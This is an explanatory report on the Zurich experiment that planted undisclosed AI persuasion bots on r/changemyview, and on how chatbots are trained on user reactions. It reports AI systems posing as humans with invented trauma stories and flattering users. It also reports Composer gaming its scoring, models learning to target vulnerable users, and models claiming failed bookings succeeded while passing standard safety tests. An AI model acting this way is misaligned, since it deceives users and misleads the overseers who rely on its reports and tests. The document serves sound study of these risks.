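The University of Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two points. They told participants nothing until the experiment was over, and they posted undisclosed AI content, which the forum bans.

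According to the moderators' public statement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee had never assessed two of the three conditions, including the one that profiled people from their posting history. The extended abstract still describes the study as approved by the committee.

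The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as they had planned from the start and before anyone had caught them. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised for it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking for a public apology, an internal review and advice against publication.

The university replied that it had investigated carefully and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to oppose publication, saying that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The moderators were not satisfied, and on 26 April they told the forum's members what had happened and listed the 13 accounts that were still active.

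Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days the university told reporters that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It also said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers at first defended the experiment but later issued a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

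It remains unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. Yet the university had also investigated the principal investigator and issued the warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the reports of profiling were a concern, but that the first step was to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. As of December 2026, the results of Reddit's legal demands and the university's investigation do not appear to be public. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit promised more checks that its users are human.

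### The case for the experiment

The researchers argued that a study with consent cannot show how people behave when they suspect nothing. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and people who expect an attempt at persuasion may put up their guard. In the researchers' view, platforms need to prepare for persuasion that users don't suspect, because real propagandists do not ask for consent.

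The researchers also had reasons to think the harm would be small. Posters on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own opinions, so the bots gave them something they had requested. By the researchers' count, the surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that receives about 7,000. A person read each comment before it was posted. The researchers also disclosed the experiment themselves, which let the forum learn how easily bots could pass as members. According to the abstract, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

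Some of this is persuasive. Posters had invited disagreement, and there is no evidence that anyone came away with a worse opinion about teachers' pay. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but also called informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics.

The human check is the least reassuring part of the defence, because it let through the invented account of a rape and, according to The Decoder, an argument that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

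### The critics

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports Fiesler's view that deceiving people in online communities without consent is not low-risk, and that the forum's reaction showed the experiment had done harm. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum to get away from the hostility of other social media, told Ho of feeling violated, but thought the researchers had meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

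Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum than about individual posters. People change their minds there because they believe they are talking to other people. If they start to suspect bots, the forum may no longer help them do that. This harm can affect even members who never encountered a bot, and it does not depend on how many comments the bots made, so the researchers' figure of 10 to 15 a day does not address it.

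Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, thought the main problem was that the researchers wilfully broke rules on which a community had built its trust. Sprumont also found the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". Scientific quality matters ethically because the case for waiving consent rests on the value of the findings. This study had no human control group, and more than half its posts were missing from the analysis, so its findings have less value to set against the deception.

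In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described what an ethics committee should have asked. Hurst said a study without consent should carry only the risks of daily life, there should be no other scientific way to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Participants should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Research in a community also requires permission from whoever runs it, as it would in a school. Hurst thought the use of a fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, but admitted that a committee might not have foreseen it.

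The experiment fails Hurst's tests most clearly on permission, because the researchers did not ask the moderators for it. The moderators wrote that they would have refused, which explains the omission but hardly excuses it. They had helped more than a dozen research teams before, so they were not hostile to science.

### Whether there was another way

The moderators pointed to OpenAI as proof that an alternative existed. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on any member. This avoids the ethical problem, but the people who wrote the posts never read the models' replies. The test therefore cannot show whether those replies would have changed their minds, which is what the Zurich researchers wanted to find out.

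Velez and colleagues came closer to studying unaware people in their eight-week trial of hidden arguments about universal basic income. Participants had enrolled in a study but did not know that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. This undermines the claim that researchers can study unaware people only if they get no consent at all. The trial's very small effect is not comparable with the Zurich result, because the Zurich bots wrote whole comments for people who had asked to be argued with.

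The researchers' defence is partly right, because a chatbot that people know is a chatbot cannot show how they respond to a machine posing as a rape survivor or a veteran. However, a forum could ask its members in advance whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments over the coming months, and include only those who agreed. These members would be somewhat more suspicious than usual, which would make the results less realistic. With that agreement, researchers could also have left some posts without a bot comment, which would have fixed the largest flaw in the Zurich design.

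### Compared with everyday chatbot use

The most obvious difference between the Zurich experiment and an ordinary conversation with a chatbot is that the experiment hid the chatbot's identity. People who open ChatGPT know that a program is answering. It may flatter or misinform them, but they are unlikely to accept a story about its childhood as evidence. Such invented stories were persuasive on r/changemyview because posters believed a person was writing. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how far a chatbot would move the same people if they knew what it was.

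Unlike most everyday chatbot use, the experiment also had random assignment, done by software, and an outcome that the researchers had chosen in advance. A delta is an imperfect sign that someone changed their mind, but it is meant to indicate that, whereas a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply may only mean that the user liked it.

In these two respects, the study was more of a controlled experiment than ordinary deployment is, but less honest. Companies' A/B tests are controlled in the same way, and users may know just as little about them. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of researchers who study technology companies, condemned the Zurich experiment. It added that companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists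 face. It gave no count, and outsiders have little means of counting these experiments unless companies disclose them.

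## How users' reactions become training data

In one condition of the Zurich experiment, the bots used a model that the researchers had trained on comments awarded deltas, so past members' reactions shaped what later members read. Chatbot companies can also train models on reactions to their own products. How widely a single reaction affects later replies depends on what the company stores and whether it changes the model.

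### Four arrangements

A language model's reply depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A user's reaction can change either the text or the weights.

| Arrangement | What is learned | How fast | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, no memory | What a user wants in this conversation | By the next reply | The model, until the conversation ends |
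| Fixed model that remembers the user | A user's lasting preferences and circumstances | By the next conversation | The model together with its memory, for that user only |
| Model retrained periodically on logs | Which replies users tend to like, correct or come back to | Weeks or months | The training process, which changes the weights, and the company, which picks the version to release |
| Model updated continually | The same | Hours or a day | Mostly the training process, while the company monitors it |

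With a fixed model and no memory, a user who writes "shorter, please" changes only the conversation history, H. The policy π stays the same but produces shorter replies because H is different.

Memory carries the adjustment into the user's later conversations. Systems commonly keep notes about the user and add them to the model's input. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) avoid notes in *UPSHIFT*. For each of a user's past conversations, they record the model's internal numerical state as it writes its first reply and subtract this from its state as it writes a reply after feedback. They average these differences and add the result to the model's state when the same user asks something new. They tested the method on 40 simulated users, with another language model judging which replies each user would prefer. The best version raised the model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head contests,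 from 1,364 to 1,605, which by the usual formula means winning about 80% of direct comparisons with the original. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't affect replies to other users.

Through periodic retraining, some users' reactions affect the replies that everyone gets. A later version of a chatbot may learn from the reaction to a reply, though the version that wrote the reply does not. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

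Cursor, a company that makes programming software, updates its coding model Composer almost continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor converts users' responses to the current version into scores, uses them to adjust the weights, and releases the new version if it has not become worse on standard tests. Learning from deployment in this way is still unusual. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes it, describes training on data prepared in advance as the prevailing approach.

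A product can combine these arrangements. ChatGPT, for example, remembers users and also receives periodic updates.

### Ratings and what they reward

A thumbs-up applies to one reply, but a company can train a model to predict thumbs-ups and then use it to score replies that nobody has rated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict five reactions to a reply: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

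The predictions turned out to be unsafe to optimise directly, for four reasons:

- Users seldom rated a clarifying question but did rate the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the predictor favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.
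- The user's mood earlier in the conversation influenced the score of the latest reply.

The last two problems are cases of confounding. Comparing several possible replies to the same conversation removes much of this confounding, as it did for the reward model in the *Science* experiments, but the first two problems remain because a reply can itself contain a question or a compliment. Nie and colleagues therefore based their main score on comparisons by trained annotators, and used the predicted thumbs-ups and continuations only to help choose replies as training examples.

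At Cursor, by contrast, the scoring encouraged clarifying questions. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it could not lose points for bad code if it asked a question instead. Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, until staff noticed and changed the scoring. Cursor had also been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it.

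### Turning corrections into training pairs

Users also react in words. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request of a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.51% |
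| Another attempt, without anything new | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Excluding first requests, more than a third of messages gave some feedback or clarification, while fewer than 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts with feedback. People who got what they wanted may have left by then, and the category also includes users who were refining their own request, so this figure does not mean that long conversations make people dissatisfied.

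Jin and colleagues turn users' corrections into training data. Suppose a user asks for an argument, receives one and writes back that it needs statistics. A model rewrites the original reply to include them. A reward model then scores both versions, and the researchers discard the rewrite if it scores lower. If the rewrite passes this and a further quality check, they pair it with the original and mark it as preferred.

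Training on the pair minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ the original reply, and x the conversation before that reply together with a summary of the user's preferences. π is the policy in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the policy before training, β a constant that sets how strongly changes count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original. Because x does not include the correction, the model learns to supply statistics before anyone asks for them.

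For requests without useful follow-ups, Jin and colleagues generated 64 replies, scored them with a reward model given a summary of the user's past preferences, and paired the best with the worst. Ten people compared replies from the trained models with those from the original model. They preferred the trained models in 73% of comparisons for the method based on corrections and 74% for the one based on scores.

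In a test of how well replies suited particular users, training on corrections improved performance by 23.4 points with the filter but only 2.5 points without it. Some users asked for harmful things or contradicted their earlier requests. The reward model therefore strongly influenced which corrections counted.

Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones written by Llama, the model they were training. The users had therefore reacted to different replies from the ones that training marked as worse, and they never saw the rewrites. A model can learn from these data what people tend to ask for, but the data do not measure the effects of that model's own replies. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they did not test this.

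### When thanks are misleading

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested such a loop on simulated users. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, at first in a simulated online shop, and learned each night from the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp measured its progress on 50 tasks it never practised, scored from 0 to 100.

When the judge had access to the outcome of each attempt, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reaction alone.

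One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. When a shopper who wanted loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, the judge gave the attempt the maximum score. In three of five runs, one to three training examples like this on the first night were enough to make the model almost entirely stop buying things, and it never recovered.

Kongsilp's next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, which left about two lessons a day instead of 20. By day 60 the four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for unknown reasons.

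Users' reactions cannot reveal what the users don't know, even when the reactions are read perfectly. Kongsilp also simulated customer service in which customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, the larger of the two models tested solved 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. It also declined, to 13%, when trained only on real successes, so the failures in the training data probably explain only part of the drop.

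These models were tiny, and a company that pools millions of reactions is unlikely to ruin a model with three bad examples. But pooling only removes errors that cancel out. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a contract often can't check the answer before thanking it. If most of them thank it for the same plausible mistake, more data will reinforce that mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

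On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

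OpenAI explained the training in its second account, published on 2 May. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training process scores them using several reward signals, and replies with higher scores become more probable. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and newer data, together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

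An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.64 to 0.56. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

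Neither account compares the update with and without the new signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the second account, inferred that OpenAI had never before used the ratings in this way. But the first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of teaching OpenAI's models, so the update may have been new only in how it used them.

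OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

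The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. A version trained towards higher ratings will tend to do well in a test that measures ratings, even if its advice has not improved. Measuring usage would not necessarily help, since flattery also made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more willing to return.

The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that one version of ChatGPT, known inside OpenAI as "HH", won the tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it. According to the same report, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI's own accounts mention usage patterns but not return rates.

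In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates.

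The promise to block releases is the most relevant of these promises, because it means a release can be blocked on evidence other than users' approval. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, since people have time to regret bad advice, but it still misses harm that they never notice.

### How companies test versions on users

Meta's account gives the most detail about A/B tests of a chatbot. Software usually assigned 10% of users to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, the average share of the period in which users engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

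Random assignment allows a fair comparison of breadth between versions. Depth is harder to interpret, because the version can change which users are counted. Suppose 100 users each chat for 10 minutes, and a new version also attracts 20 people who chat for 4 minutes each. Average depth falls from 10 minutes to 9, although nobody has chatted less. Similarly, a version that drives away casual users can increase depth.

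The one version that failed had unusually high scores from Meta's reward model, which rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from ordinary users. But engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model rather than making the replies more engaging. Meta's team now tries to keep the win rate over the previous version below 65%.

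Another of Meta's tests shows why a company might want to retrain often. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent conversations achieved 10.6% more depth than the other.

The social media platform RedNote tested an AI search model on its users in 2026, again giving each group 10% of its traffic. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports higher engagement and suggests that users had less need to rephrase their searches. Less rephrasing would be ambiguous on its own, because people who give up also stop rephrasing. Cursor also tracks whether users keep the code that Composer writes, a measure that is harder to improve through flattery. In its A/B test, users kept edits 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

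### What is documented and what is inferred

According to the companies themselves, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ratings, Meta retrained its characters on users' conversations, Cursor updates Composer within hours, and all three run A/B tests of model behaviour. The evidence for the role of return rates at OpenAI comes from press reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports a more recent practice, in which contractors read real conversations, in some cases with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Opting out of training does not remove earlier eligible chats.

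ChatGPT's weights probably don't change after every conversation, since OpenAI describes separate updates with tests before each release. The claim that companies directly reward chatbots for bringing people back is only an inference. Meta used engagement to choose between versions of a model, and used predictions of whether users would continue a conversation to help choose training examples. Either practice can make a model more engaging, but neither rewards it each time a user returns.

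### Who is the experimenter?

A company that A/B tests a chatbot is running an experiment with the chatbot as the treatment, because it shows users different versions to learn from the results.

Chatbots are trained on users' reactions, but their replies usually aren't chosen to make those reactions informative. A chatbot sends a reply because its policy made that reply probable, and training later makes high-scoring replies more common. This resembles natural selection, in which trial and error leads to improvement without anyone planning the trials. Meta did select informative training material, favouring stored conversations for which the model's possible replies received widely differing scores. But its engineers had designed that selection rule, and it determined what the model trained on, not what users read.

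Continual updating makes the company's role harder to see, because software collects users' reactions and adjusts the model's weights several times a day. But people at Cursor still decide what counts as a good reaction and step in when the scoring goes wrong, so the term "experimenter" fits the company better than it fits its model, Composer.

The word fits a model best when the model asks a clarifying question. If a chatbot asks "Is this for your boss or a friend?" before drafting a letter, the question is useful mainly for the answer it gets. Even a fixed model with no memory can ask such questions.

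## Why learning from reactions can reward changing the user

Suppose a company scores a chatbot by how many users approve of its replies, and trains it to raise that score. The training can reward the chatbot for learning what people need, but also for making people easier to please, for instance by making them less critical of its advice.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The mathematics is simplest for systems that make predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of a self-fulfilling and a self-negating prediction. In the first, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and staff may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission.

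Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are about. Developers normally choose a model's settings, θ, to minimise its average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with settings θ, and define the performative risk as

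PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case, such as a person and what that person did, and ℓ is the model's error on that case. In Pearl's terms, D(θ) describes what happens under an intervention that sets the model to θ.

Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is already in use:

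PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is how much that error rises or falls because the new model changes people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the bracket "steering".

### A worked example of steering

Steering users can be rewarded even when it makes predictions less accurate. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an app tells each user how likely they are to keep exercising. Half the users are keen and half are reluctant. A forecast of 50% has no influence, and after it 62% of keen users and 38% of reluctant users keep going. For keen users, each 4 points the forecast rises above 50% raises that share by 1 point. For reluctant users, each 4 points it falls below 50% lowers the share by 1 point. The error is the squared difference between the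 forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for people who keep going and 0 for people who stop.

| How the company chooses the model | Forecast for keen users | Keen users who keep going | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit it to data from before the launch | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Retrain it until the forecasts stop changing | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Minimise the performative risk | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

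The forecast of 74% is 6 points too high, yet it has the smallest average error. It leads more of the keen users to keep exercising, which makes their behaviour easier to predict because it is closer to certain. Compared with the retrained model, the poorer fit adds 0.0064 to the error, but steering users removes 0.0096. The same model gives reluctant users a forecast of 26%, which lowers the share who keep exercising from 38% to 32%. The company's score has improved partly because the app discourages some people from exercising.

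In ordinary retraining, each round treats the latest data as given and fits the model to them, so the forecasts settle at 66%, where they match the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It has changed its users, but its training never rewarded it for doing so. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), repeated retraining can usually find a stable model quickly if people's responses are smooth enough. Finding the model with the lowest performative risk is usually much harder, because it requires knowing how people would respond to many models that nobody has deployed.

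*Performative Power* (2022), a paper on how far companies can steer the people who use their platforms, extends this distinction from prediction to objectives in general. If the objective is to minimise thumbs-down ratings instead of prediction errors, a chatbot can likewise reduce those ratings by suiting its users better or by making them less inclined to object.

### People who adapted to a fixed prediction

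An experiment with people shows that a predictor's accuracy can rise while the predictor stays the same. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let participants take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Since the contents were already settled, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% of people took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided its contents.

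In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds and were told after each one what the AI had supposedly predicted. The software always showed "only Box B" to one randomly chosen group and "both boxes" to the other. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although each group's prediction never changed. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was improving.

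The rise came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may simply have been learning from their payoffs. In the other group, where Box B was always full, choices barely changed. The experiment therefore shows that people's adaptation can make a predictor look better, but not that a learning system would seek out predictions with this effect.

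### Which kinds of training exploit the effect

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system exploits its own influence. They introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system's own outputs cause in the people or data it encounters. Such shifts can be welcome. For example, a collision alarm that prevents crashes also reduces the number of crashes in its own data. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with systems that improve their scores through shifts their designers did not intend. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it.

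In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the program half a point immediately but gains it a full point in the next round. The program is set to maximize only its score in the current round, so it will defect if it behaves as intended. If it mostly cooperates, it has found the incentive that was supposed to stay hidden, and it fails the test. A chatbot could face a similar trade-off if a less popular reply now made the user easier to please later.

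| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the current round's reward | Almost always passed |
| The same, with selection among many copies | Often failed, especially with many copies and frequent selection |
| The same, with an outer process that rewarded the total over several rounds | Often failed |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards | Failed in three of five runs |

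The selection method, population-based training, runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that cooperated in one round starts the next with an extra point, so it tends to score well and avoid being replaced. Each copy still learns only from its current reward, but selection favours copies whose earlier actions raised their later reward.

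Q-learning failed because of confounding. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds when it was also collecting the reward for having cooperated before. It therefore estimated about the same value for cooperation as for defection, even when it gave future rewards no weight.

A company's A/B tests could have the same effect as selection among copies. In Meta's seven-day tests, for example, a version that made users more attached to it in the first few days would show better results by the end of the week, even if no training step had rewarded attachment. This is an inference from a very simple game, and Meta's account gives no evidence that this happened in its tests.

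Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which showing people an article made them more interested in its topic. Selection among 20 recommendation programs raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate programs, selection caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that less accurate programs could not exploit the incentive. The researchers made the simulated users changeable, so the simulation can't show how changeable real readers are.

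### Training chatbots on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a full language model learns from approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on the reactions of users played by other language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

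| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, since the user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
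| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, and training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

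At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so they divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, which rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes, and a larger group that did not. Background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on these particular notes, and it held even when the model was not told that the vulnerable users were gullible.

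This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, because its behaviour changed only when users showed signs of vulnerability.

The targeting is better evidence that training can adapt a chatbot to people's existing weaknesses than that it can teach a chatbot to create new ones. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model could not gain by making a user easier to please later. It learned to recognise people who would reward encouragement immediately. The advice conversations come closer to testing whether a model learns to change users. The model's first reply influenced whether the user took the risky action, and users who took it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers built that link into the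 simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model learned to encourage vulnerable users in therapy. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

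They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. With a filter, the booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was good at recognising open encouragement of drug use but often missed these subtler tactics. In the therapy and political conversations, the model could also learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through.

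None of these experiments involved real users, so they show what this training does if some users reward bad advice, but not how many would. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough. The GPT-4o update suggests that real ratings may favour flattery too. Williams and colleagues also cite a separate study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them.

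### Later tests with simulated users

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four kinds of conversation with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies to vulnerable users became than its replies to the others.

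In therapy, larger models developed less of this targeting (the correlation between size and targeting was −0.84), but in advice and politics they developed more (+0.81 and +0.72). The difference depended on how the researchers set up the conversations. When they told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer did worse. When they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the clues in those users' writing style, the results came close to those in therapy. Larger models seem better at responding cautiously to an explicit warning, but also better at detecting and exploiting a hint that someone wants approval.

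Safety training gave more protection in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments than the results of Williams and colleagues might suggest. Two models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models the same size as those two stayed mostly safe. The training method may explain the contrast. Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence if a user liked it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write.

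In both studies, the model had access to signs of which users were vulnerable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when those signs are mostly unavailable. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

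The original model sided with 34% of the posters who were in the wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users during training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, while training without such users left it almost unchanged. Training with them also made the model side with blameless posters more often, and it still distinguished between the two groups at least as well as before.

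Asking for honesty barely helped. Among posters in the wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them so and by 13 points for those who made no request. But when the simulated users' goals were stated during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of those seeking validation, whether or not they were in the wrong, and became stricter with the others. A chatbot trained on reactions could therefore give bad advice to the people who reward it, or to everyone, depending on how well it can identify those people.

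Zhang and colleagues also examined publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of the six they could use were more likely than the models they were built from to side with posters who had asked for honesty and were in the wrong. These comparisons are less conclusive because the released models differ from the originals in several ways. All the controlled training in these studies used simulated users.

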